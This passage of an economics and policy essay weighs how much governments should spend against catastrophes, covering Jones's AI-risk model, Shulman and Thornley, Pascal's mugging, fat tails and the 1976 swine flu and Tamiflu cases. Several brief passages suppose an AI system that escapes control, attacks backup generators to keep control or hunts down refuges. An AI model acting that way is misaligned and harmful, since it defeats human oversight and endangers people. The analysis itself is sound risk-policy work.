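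Martin and Pindyck also tried rough figures for seven real dangers: a major pandemic, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. The amounts people should be willing to pay to prevent each one alone add up to about 46% of consumption, but preventing all seven is worth only 34%. Each seemed worth the cost of preventing on its own, yet the best plan was to prevent five and leave out climate catastrophe and earthquakes. When Martin and Pindyck assumed that losses hurt poorer people much more, the best plan included climate catastrophe and left out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

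These results are too sensitive to guide policy directly. Martin and Pindyck call several of their inputs speculative, and their list of catastrophes doesn't include AI. But the general point matters for any proposal to spend several percent of national income on one danger. It matters much less for a £10 million monitoring programme, or for AI safety spending at its present scale, which is far too small to affect what a country can afford to do about pandemics.

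Many small projects can still add up to a large cost. In another of their examples, a country faces many identical small disasters, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. The country should prevent only about 17 of them.

### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considered spending large enough for these interactions to matter. He began with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many AI experts think the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least that high, so he asked whether a similar sacrifice would be reasonable.

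His calculation depends on the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million. Economists estimate this from what people will pay for small improvements in safety. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

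In the model, people choose how much to spend over a period of about ten years, and AI either causes human extinction at the end of the period or doesn't. The risk falls with spending along a curve like the one for dikes, except that some of it always remains. With *R* for the risk and *x* for spending,

R(x) = (1 − φ)R₀ + φR₀e^(−αx).

*R₀* is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

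Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

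The best budget falls if spending is either much less or much more effective than in the baseline, as it can with dikes. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible, including an initial risk of up to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, generally because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

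These percentages look too high on Jones's own inputs. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP would cost each person about $85,000 and remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the marginal rule would set the budget at zero. The discrepancy seems to come from the units in this draft of the paper, which measures the value of remaining life in years of consumption but counts ten years of reduced consumption as if they were one.

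Large budgets become reasonable if the risk is higher or spending reduces it more effectively. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the initial risk is 5% and the other baseline assumptions stay the same, spending a year's GDP would cut the risk by 1.25 percentage points. That reduction would be worth $125,000 per person and would still cost $85,000. Jones's claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified therefore needs stronger assumptions than his baseline. He told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give an exact figure.

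His curve may also understate the value of the first few billion dollars. He assumes that each dollar removes the same small fraction of the remaining removable risk, but a research field with little money probably has some unusually good unfunded projects. A government can look for those projects without deciding whether to spend 16% of GDP.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess a much smaller package for the United States. It includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as at least 5 billion deaths, by at least 0.1 percentage points.

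If 5 billion of the world's roughly 9 billion people died, each American would have about a 5 in 9 chance of being among them. The package would therefore save, on average,

0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000 American lives.

Shulman and Thornley use the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, $7 million a life, which makes this worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume the government pays all the costs at once and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. With assumptions they consider more realistic, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits exceed $8 trillion.

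About 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to people already alive, so the case for spending doesn't depend on caring about future generations. Shulman and Thornley see this as an advantage with voters, since arguments that count all possible future people can seem to justify almost any sacrifice.

The weakest figure is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a large set of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claiming that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. If the true reduction were 0.05 percentage points, the benefit would be $323 billion and the package would fail the test on the cautious assumptions.

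A package of measures can also be worth its cost as a whole even if some of its parts are not. Biological defence accounts for about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion itemised, and experience partly justifies that spending. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures cost each year.

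The AI measures cost at most $10 billion over the decade. They have no such record, but they also don't need to achieve as much. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it reduces the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. If the chance of an AI catastrophe over the decade is 1%, about what Shulman and Thornley's sources imply, the spending has to remove only 0.15% of that risk. If the chance is 0.01%, the spending has to remove about 15% of it, which is much harder.

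Shulman and Thornley's AI measures cost about $1 billion a year, while Jones's baseline comes to more than $4 trillion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Shulman and Thornley test whether a particular package is worth its price, not where spending should stop.

### What if nobody knows whether the money works?

Dutch engineers can estimate α from tide records, which show how often the sea reaches each height. AI researchers have no such records. They can measure how many of an AI system's forbidden actions a monitoring program catches, but not how much this reduces the chance of a catastrophe. A critic could reasonably call every budget based on such a number a guess. Some safety work might even increase the danger, for example by making powerful systems easier to sell or giving their developers false confidence.

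One response is to calculate how effective a programme would have to be to justify its cost, then ask whether that is believable. For the AI measures, the required reduction in risk is one in 65,000. Anyone who doubts that $10 billion of research could achieve even that has to explain why, while a proposal to spend $1 trillion would have to defend a reduction 100 times as large. The method works best when the required reduction is clearly easy or clearly out of reach, and people will still disagree about the cases in between.

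A government can also pay for a pilot to find out whether a programme would work before funding it in full. Suppose a £100 million programme has a 1% chance of working and, if it works, lowers the chance of a £1 trillion loss by half a percentage point. Success would be worth £5 billion, so the programme is worth £50 million on average, half its cost. A £5 million pilot that reliably showed whether the programme would work would be a much better purchase. The government would have a 1% chance of going ahead and gaining £4.9 billion after paying for the programme, so the pilot is worth about £49 million.

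The pilot is worth running only if its result could change the decision, just as a monitor is useful only if it can trigger a response. A good result could also be misleading, because a method that controls today's AI systems may fail on more capable ones. If the pilot were wrong often enough, it would be worth less than the £5 million it costs. This is a reason to repeat tests as AI systems improve and to fund several different methods, since if one fails on new systems, the others may still work.

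The objection is therefore much stronger against very large budgets than against small ones. It counts against committing 16% of GDP to research whose results nobody can measure, partly because there may be too few trained researchers to use the money well. But it does little to show that a government should spend nothing. Because little is known about how effective the spending would be, the first projects might be either useless or extremely good value, and the government can stop funding the useless ones.

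### Preparing for consequences that many risks share

Some spending, such as on hospital generators, helps in many kinds of emergency, so justifying it doesn't require a good estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. The UK government calls this preparing for "common consequences". The 2026 register includes a new risk called "digital resilience failure", based on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024. A company that learned to work without its computers after that outage would also be better prepared for a runaway AI agent.

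The economics are attractive because the benefits add up across causes while the government pays only once. Suppose it could spend £100 million on paper records, spare equipment and staff training that would save £2 billion if hospitals lost their computer systems for two weeks. The chances over five years are invented:

| Cause | Chance over five years | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Software faults and storms | 4% | £80 million |
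| Cyber attacks by people | 3% | £60 million |
| Loss of control of an AI system | 0.5% | £10 million |
| Total | 7.5% | £150 million |

None of these causes would justify the spending alone, but together they do. The government should buy the equipment even if the estimate of the AI risk is wrong by a factor of ten. The total saving would be £141 million if the true chance were ten times lower and £240 million if it were ten times higher, so officials can agree on the purchase even if they disagree about AI.

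Martin and Pindyck's model gives a similar result. They suggest treating two catastrophes as one if a single policy would prevent both. In their example with two identical disasters, if paying 35% of consumption once prevented both, people would keep 65% in each period. Total welfare would be −3.08, far better than under any of the three original choices.

Shared preparation has limits even against ordinary emergencies. It usually reduces the damage but not the chance of the event, and one disaster can overwhelm several services at once. The government advises organisations to check whether their plans would still work if, for example, power and water failed together. This advice is especially relevant to AI because an AI system attacking computer networks could cause several simultaneous failures, including in the communications that emergency services rely on.

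The approach covers a bounded loss of control best, but even then officials need some abilities that other emergencies don't require. They have to find out which data centres are running copies of the system, get the operators to shut those copies down, and check that none are left. A stockpile of generators doesn't help with this. Unless these abilities are also useful against human hackers, the AI risk has to justify most of their cost.

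Shared preparation is much less useful if the AI system responds to it. A system trying to keep control might attack backup generators first or wait until supplies ran out, which a storm can't do. Shulman and Thornley mention refuges designed to help civilisation recover from a catastrophe. These could be useful after a pandemic or a nuclear war, but would offer little protection from an AI system that was still active and could find them.

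It also does little about a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI. No single day would look like an emergency, so nobody would open the stockpile or send out the response teams. Nor does it do much about a strict loss of control, which could leave no survivors to help. In both cases, the money has to go on prevention, and each measure has to be worth its cost for the AI risk alone.

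## Can a tiny probability of a vast loss take over a budget?

The rule that a government should stop spending when the last pound saves only a pound keeps budgets reasonable as long as the possible loss has a limit. Suppose a threat has a one in a trillion chance of killing all 8 billion people, and each life counts as £2 million. Removing the threat is then worth £16,000. But if the calculation also includes 10³⁰ people who might otherwise live in the future, removing it is worth £2 × 10²⁴, more than ten billion times what the world produces in a year. The threat would then always take priority over hospitals and flood defences, even if it were a thousand times less likely. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is always better than a certain but more modest one.

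### Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs anything they might give up in this life. Critics can attribute the argument's problems to its use of infinity, which causes paradoxes elsewhere too. Pascal's mugging is a version of the problem that uses only finite numbers.

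In the dialogue by Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal sensibly answers that the more the mugger promises, the less he believes him. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep his word, at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is

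1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 days,

so Pascal gives him the wallet.

Pascal could have kept lowering the probability as the promise grew, but this may not be enough. In *Pascal's Mugging*, the blog post that named the problem, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to kill a number of people too large to write out in full. A few symbols can define such a number. On the usual formal versions of Occam's razor, a claim becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer, so a few more symbols make the threat vastly larger but only somewhat less likely.

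The stranger might be just as likely to kill the people only if he *does* get the money, and the two possibilities might cancel out. But they would have to cancel exactly, because even a tiny difference in probability, multiplied by so many lives, would outweigh everything else. Yudkowsky would not pay, but he worried about an AI system that followed the arithmetic and lacked the common sense to stop. He admitted he had no satisfactory solution.

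### The dismal theorem

Government economists don't meet magic muggers, but Martin Weitzman of Harvard found a similar problem in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It depends on how fast the chance of a loss falls as the loss gets larger. In this invented example, both risks start with a 1% chance of losing £1 billion. Each time the loss grows tenfold, the chance becomes 20 times smaller for Risk C but only five times smaller for Risk D:

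| Loss | Risk C: chance | Risk C: expected loss | Risk D: chance | Risk D: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | 1% | £10 million | 1% | £10 million |
| £10 billion | 0.05% | £5 million | 0.2% | £20 million |
| £100 billion | 0.0025% | £2.5 million | 0.04% | £40 million |
| £1 trillion | 0.000125% | £1.25 million | 0.008% | £80 million |

The total for Risk C never exceeds £20 million however many rows an analyst adds, but the total for Risk D grows without limit. Most of Risk D's total always comes from the last row, which the analyst knows least about.

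Economists call the tail of a distribution "fat" if the probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that limited data tend to produce fat tails. Suppose analysts know that a quantity follows a bell curve and know its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. The chance of a value more than six standard deviations above the average is then about one in a billion. If they have to estimate the standard deviation from ten observations, that chance rises to about one in 15,000, because the true variation may be much greater than the estimate. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number removes the problem, and disasters are too rare to supply much data.

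Weitzman combined this with the common assumption that an extra pound is worth more to people the poorer they are, without limit as they approach having nothing. The expected value of protecting future consumption then becomes infinite. This result is called the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means society should give up almost all its income to reduce global warming slightly.

Weitzman did not recommend letting such a risk take over a budget. He got a finite answer by limiting the possible loss, using something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. But the right amount to spend then depends heavily on a limit that nobody knows how to set. He also concluded that a speculative probability is no reason to ignore a catastrophe, since more uncertainty about the tail makes the expected loss larger. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these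 basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

The Yale economist William Nordhaus objected to Weitzman's assumption that having nothing is infinitely bad. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumption, they should pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies accept tiny risks of complete disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive, and it is hard to call them irrational for it.

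Nordhaus also showed that the expected loss can be finite even when the tail is fat by the usual definition, as with Risk C. Whether it is infinite depends on how fat the tail is compared with how strongly people dislike being poor. To judge whether the theorem applied in practice, he examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of cases, but the tail did not seem fat enough for the theorem to apply.

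This evidence is only moderately reassuring. When Nordhaus included only falls of more than 70%, the tail looked fatter, and on that estimate the theorem would apply if people's aversion to risk were at the upper end of the range that economists consider plausible. His data also can't include a disaster that left no country to record it. Nordhaus thought economists should keep looking for risks to which the theorem might apply, such as asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

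He also points out that the theorem concerns how bad a risk is, not what a government can do about it, so even an infinite expected loss doesn't justify spending on a disaster that nobody can prevent.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, looked at what happens when the value of an extra pound stops rising at some point. He compared two distributions of future warming, both with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. One has a thin tail, with a 0.7% chance of exceeding 10°C, and the other has a fat tail, with a 4.1% chance. In his model, warming of 10°C destroys 91% of consumption. His formulas give these values for an extra pound of future consumption, which would be worth 1 with no warming:

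| Warming at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63 |
| never | 13 | infinite |

Any limit makes the result finite. If the limit is low, the thin-tailed risk justifies more spending than the fat-tailed one, because moderate warming is more likely under it. But the figures in the fat-tailed column still vary greatly with the limit. Pindyck has shown that a fat tail doesn't have to take over the budget, but someone still has to decide how bad the worst outcome is.

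### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

One simple way to stop tiny probabilities from dominating is to treat any probability below a threshold as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to avoid maximizing expected utility*, defends a version of this rule, which philosophers call Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The rule lets us ignore the mugger, much as people ignore meteorites when they cross a road.

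If people ignore risks below a cut-off probability, the result depends on how finely they divide up the possibilities, which is also a problem with scores on a risk matrix. With a cut-off of one in a million, an engineer could ignore 100 separate ways for a chemical plant to explode, each with a chance of one in 10 million, even though the total chance of an explosion is one in 100,000.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists further problems. Below the cut-off, people would no longer care whether a risk was one in 2 million or one in 2 billion, or whether an accident that unlikely would kill ten people or everyone. Cibinel (2023) argues that attempts to make the rule precise lead either back to fanaticism or to circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

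These objections count most against a cut-off as a principle of rational choice. A cut-off can work well enough as an office rule for saving time if officials first add related risks together and make exceptions for the worst outcomes. But an unlikely catastrophe would be one of those exceptions, so the rule does little to help with the risks that prompted it.

### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

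A limit on value, like Pindyck's, also stops the mugger, because beyond some point he can't offer anything that Pascal would value much more. It too has a price. Suppose a government measures the badness of *N* billion deaths as

1 − e^(−N),

which can never exceed 1. Five billion deaths then score 0.993, and 8 billion score 0.9997. The government would prefer a 49.5% chance of losing all 8 billion people to a 50% chance of losing 5 billion, so it would accept 3 billion more deaths in the disaster to make it half a percentage point less likely.

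A much higher limit would avoid this choice, but would also let smaller probabilities dominate the budget. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that badness has a limit, since another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad because others have already suffered. They also point out that such a limit can make today's best choice depend on remote events that nobody can influence. For example, if badness adds up across history towards a maximum, a government might need to know how many people died in ancient plagues before deciding how hard to try to prevent the next one.

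### Discounting claims with little evidence

In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people should combine any estimate with what they already know about similar projects, and give rougher estimates less weight.

Suppose the benefits of charitable projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a new project's benefit is *X*, with a standard error just as large as *X* itself. If both follow bell curves, the best combined estimate is

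X / (1 + X²).

A claimed benefit of 1 shrinks to 0.5, 10 to about 0.1, and 1,000 to about 0.001. Claiming a larger benefit without better evidence therefore makes the project less attractive. Sensible people seem to treat the mugger in much the same way, finding him less convincing each time he raises his offer.

The result depends on assuming that the starting distribution is a bell curve. Some projects, such as the eradication of smallpox, have done far more good than most. If analysts give the starting distribution a fat tail to allow for such exceptions, they discount large claims much less. An analyst who insists on the bell curve will almost never believe that a project is exceptional, even when it is. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations, and considers how far this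 would protect him from future muggers.

Doubts about evidence don't always justify a smaller budget. If an expert puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the possibility of a mistake in the reasoning is usually a reason to assume a higher probability. Karnofsky's argument applies instead to the claim that a particular project would prevent the disaster. An official can therefore believe, without contradiction, that a risk is larger than the experts say and that a proposed remedy is worth less than its supporters say.

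### Accepting the conclusion

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson doesn't find fanaticism attractive, but he argues in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) that the alternatives are worse. One reason is that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to base decisions on distant, irrelevant events.

Beckstead and Thomas explain why it is so hard to reject. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. The man agrees, and the devil offers 100 years at 99.8%, then 1,000 years at 99.7%. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 swaps, the man has a ticket for 10 to the power of 50,000 years, with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

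To avoid this, he has to refuse one of the swaps, even though it would give him ten times as much for a trivial extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call refusing such a swap "timid" and taking every swap "reckless". The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. They show that every theory for valuing uncertain prospects has one of these three faults.

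In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues for following expected value because good and bad luck tend to even out over a long series of decisions. This is a good argument for a health ministry that makes thousands of choices a year, each with a fair chance of helping. It is much weaker when the chance of success is one in 10 quadrillion, because a government that took a million such gambles would almost certainly lose every one.

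The most practical course for a public budget is probably to combine a stated limit on the worst loss with strong scepticism about remedies with little evidence behind them. Neither solves the philosophical problem, but people can challenge a limit that a government has published, and taxpayers have some reason to object if the use of their money depends on an invented number of future people.

### The argument from ruin

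In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and four co-authors gave a different reason for caution. They argue that cost-benefit analysis fails for harm that is both irreversible and able to spread through the whole world. A gambler who loses everything can't keep playing to collect later winnings, so averages over many rounds are misleading.

Taleb and his co-authors also point out that small risks of ruin build up. If humanity took 100 gambles a year, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation, it would have a 63% chance of destroying itself within a century. They therefore want anyone who introduces something that carries such a risk to show that it is safe, and they think uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution. They applied this reasoning to genetically modified crops but not to individual nuclear power stations, because they expected harm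 from a reactor to stay fairly local.

Because small risks add up, it makes sense to assess a whole series of gambles together. This argument is weaker as a rule for a single decision, since almost any action has some imaginable chance of leading to ruin. It also doesn't show how a government should divide its money among several threats when it can't afford to prevent them all.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions can also harm people. A regulator who delays a new drug to rule out side effects protects some patients, but others may die waiting for it. A rule against taking any serious risk would forbid both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators also consider what the precautions would cost.

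His objection applies to AI too. Suppose, for illustration, that a ten-year ban on advanced AI would delay medical discoveries that could save 100,000 lives a year. The delay would lead to a million deaths. Preventing a 1% chance that AI kills 8 billion people would save 80 million lives on average, which would easily justify the ban, but preventing a one in a million chance would save only 8,000. The expected lives saved equal the lives lost at a probability of one in 8,000. Someone who gave great weight to future generations would accept the ban at a much lower probability, but would still need a rough estimate of that probability, which the argument from ruin was supposed to make unnecessary.

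### Probability neglect

Sunstein also argued that strong emotions make people concentrate on how bad an outcome is and forget how unlikely it is. He called this "probability neglect". One of his main pieces of evidence was an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, published in 2001 as *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

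| Outcome to avoid | At a 1% chance | At a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid 18 times as much to avoid a likely loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one. They paid only about 1.4 times as much to avoid a likely shock as to avoid an unlikely one, although the likely shock was 99 times as probable.

The questions were hypothetical, and an electric shock is very different from human extinction, so the experiment doesn't show how voters would react to a one in a million risk from AI. But it suggests a test for officials. If they would fund a programme at the same level whether the risk was 1% or one in a million, they are probably responding to the story rather than the probability. The test can also reveal the opposite mistake, since officials who would spend nothing in either case are neglecting the probability too.

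### Is AI such a case?

People sometimes dismiss spending on AI safety as Pascal's mugging. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Pascal's mugging* notes that the term applies only when the stakes are very high and the probability is very small, and that people sometimes misuse it for anything with high stakes. Specialists and forecasters have given probabilities for an AI catastrophe that range from whole percentages to hundredths of a percent, depending on the threshold for catastrophe and the period. These are far larger than the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion.

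The difference matters even if a government counts only people who are alive today. The United Kingdom has about 70 million people, and at £2 million each their lives are worth £140 trillion. The value of a safety programme then depends on the chance that AI would kill them all:

| Chance of the catastrophe | Value of removing a thousandth of the risk | Value of removing all of it |
|---|---|---|
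| 1% | £1.4 billion | £1.4 trillion |
| 0.1% | £140 million | £140 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | £1,400 | £1.4 million |

At a probability of 1% or 0.1%, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning supports a substantial programme if there is good reason to think it would work. Pindyck reached a similar conclusion about climate change. He argued that if a threat is nearly existential and "not totally improbable", and people can reduce it, they should, and that this doesn't require a theory of fat tails. At one in 100 million, even a perfect remedy is worth only about what a small monitoring team costs. Anyone who wanted to spend billions at that probability would have to justify it by counting future generations or assuming unlimited stakes, and the problem of the mugger would then apply.

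On the British risk matrix, 0.1% and one in 100 million both get the lowest likelihood score, so an official can't tell from the score which kind of argument is needed to justify a budget. A critic can fairly call all the published percentages guesses. But to show that a risk estimated at 1% is a case of Pascal's mugging, the critic has to argue that the estimate is at least many thousands of times too high, and that claim also needs evidence.

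One person's effect on a risk can be tiny even when the risk itself is not. Suppose a $10 billion research programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000. A donor who gives $5,000 pays for one two-millionth of the programme, and on average lowers the chance by about one in 130 billion. If the catastrophe would kill 5 billion people, the donation saves one life for every $130,000 on average, which is not an absurd price, even though the probability is like one the mugger might offer. If all 2 million donors withheld their money because their individual effects were so small, the programme would get no funding.

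The Effective Altruism Forum's entry compares this to voting. If a vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election, and the better result is worth £100 to each of 60 million people, the vote is worth £600 on average. Few people would call voting for that reason a case of Pascal's mugging.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) shows how easily this reasoning can go too far. A mugger in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint, relying on plausible claims that humanity could have a long future and that an everyday action has a minute chance of affecting it. A donor to a research programme can have some evidence that the money helps, such as a monitoring method that catches more of an AI system's forbidden actions. Pascal has no comparable reason to think that the pint makes humanity safer, since buying it could just as easily do harm. The evidence for some AI safety projects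 may be weaker than their supporters believe, so a funder should ask what evidence there is that a project reduces the risk at all.

Unlike the donor, an AI company deciding whether to release a dangerous model could change the risk by far more than one in 130 billion, so it can't dismiss its effect as too small to matter.

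## What happened when governments prepared too much or too little?

Governments have often had to decide how much to spend preparing for a disaster that might never happen. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and in 2020 the United Kingdom faced a pandemic after years of planning for a different one. Such decisions are easy to judge unfairly, because a precaution against a 5% risk will look unnecessary 95% of the time, even if it was worth the money. A fair judgment depends on what officials knew when they decided and whether they changed course as they learned more.

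### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In early 1976 influenza spread through Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, and one sick recruit died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified his virus as swine flu. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the new virus, but investigators found no sign of it passing between people anywhere else.

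Joseph Califano, who became health secretary the following year, asked two Harvard professors to reconstruct what the government did next. Their account, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), reports that most of the experts who met at the CDC on 10 March privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They did not tell one another these figures, though some gave them anonymously to a Delphi study a few weeks later, according to the notes in the National Academies Press edition.

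The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo in which he called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility" and cited the 1918 pandemic. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, and an official told him it was "unknown". That morning Mathews wrote to the White House budget director that the virus was likely to kill a million Americans that year. Five days earlier, the assessment had been a fairly small chance of an epidemic of unknown severity.

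Sencer wanted the government to buy enough vaccine for all 213 million Americans and give it to them within three months. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs, which they had to order within two weeks, so he presented the whole plan as "go or no go". But the deadline applied only to making the vaccine. Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the 10 March meeting, had asked what evidence would lead the government to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered him. CDC staff had already rejected a stockpile, arguing that a vaccine takes two weeks to give immunity and that in that time flu could spread through a city and air travellers could carry it further.

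President Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress provided $135 million. Disputes over children's doses and legal liability delayed the first injections until October. By 16 December more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, twice as many as in any previous flu season, but there was still no epidemic. Doctors had reported Guillain-Barré syndrome, an often paralysing and sometimes fatal illness, among vaccinated people, and the government suspended the programme. Early estimates put vaccinated people's risk of developing the syndrome at about one in 105,000, eleven times that of unvaccinated people, and their risk of dying from it at one in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinated people would have about 380 cases, about 35 of which would have occurred without the vaccine, and 20 deaths.

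Neustadt and Fineberg think that the government was bound to respond in some way. They criticise Sencer for combining manufacture, planning and vaccination in one decision. They would have had the government make the vaccine, then wait for a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size, much as asteroid watchers now do. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending, also recommended reviewing such programmes at fixed points. Sencer replied that the government had reviewed this one three times. But officials had never written down which findings would change their minds, so they had little to check at each review.

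Waiting would not have saved much money, since Sencer expected $100 million of the cost to be for the vaccine itself. Its advantage was that it might have spared some people an unnecessary injection. Suppose that, in a pandemic, vaccinating at once would have saved 10,000 more lives than waiting for a second outbreak. At a 2% chance of a pandemic, that is 200 lives on average, far more than the 20 deaths from the side effect. By October there had been no second outbreak. If the chance of a pandemic had fallen to 0.1% by then, vaccinating at once would have saved only ten lives on average and still caused about 20 deaths.

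Officials didn't know about the side effect in October, but Alexander thought, more generally, that doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies unless people clearly needed it. On these invented figures, the March decision was reasonable, but going ahead in October without asking whether the risk had changed is much harder to defend.

### Britain's antiviral stockpile

In 2005, when avian flu was causing worldwide concern, British ministers agreed to stockpile enough Tamiflu to treat a quarter of the population in a flu pandemic. The Department of Health considered the matter so urgent that it made this first purchase without a business case, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013).

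The department did write a business case in 2008, when it wanted to raise coverage to 80%. It calculated that a package of drugs and vaccines would bring net benefits of £10.5 billion to £32.4 billion a year if pandemics were as bad as its worst case. The calculation assumed that antivirals would reduce hospital admissions and deaths by 40–50%, although the Cabinet Office had found no published evidence that they reduced deaths. Government advisers had inferred the figure partly from unpublished data on American insurance claims.

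A pandemic arrived in 2009, but it was far milder than the worst case. Between 2006 and 2013 the department spent £424 million on Tamiflu and the rest of its £560 million on Relenza, a similar drug, in case the virus became resistant to Tamiflu. Of nearly 40 million units of Tamiflu, patients used 2.4 million and the department wrote off 10 million. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the drug expires. But the department wrote off £74 million of Tamiflu early because the National Health Service couldn't show that it had stored the drug properly.

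Researchers also disagreed about how well Tamiflu worked. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, concluded in 2006 that it was effective. It withdrew an updated review in 2010, after a reader questioned its use of an analysis sponsored by Roche, Tamiflu's manufacturer. Eight of the ten trials in that analysis were unpublished. Cochrane's 2012 review found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about 21 hours, but found no evidence that it kept people out of hospital. A 2013 review of patients from the 2009 pandemic found that early treatment had reduced deaths among people already in hospital. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a trial because the patients who received the drug early may have differed from the others.

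The National Audit Office still thought a stockpile was probably justified under more cautious assumptions about the drug. Members of Parliament were more critical. Channel 4 News reported that Richard Bacon, a leading member of the Public Accounts Committee, said the case for a stockpile of that size rested on judgement rather than evidence.

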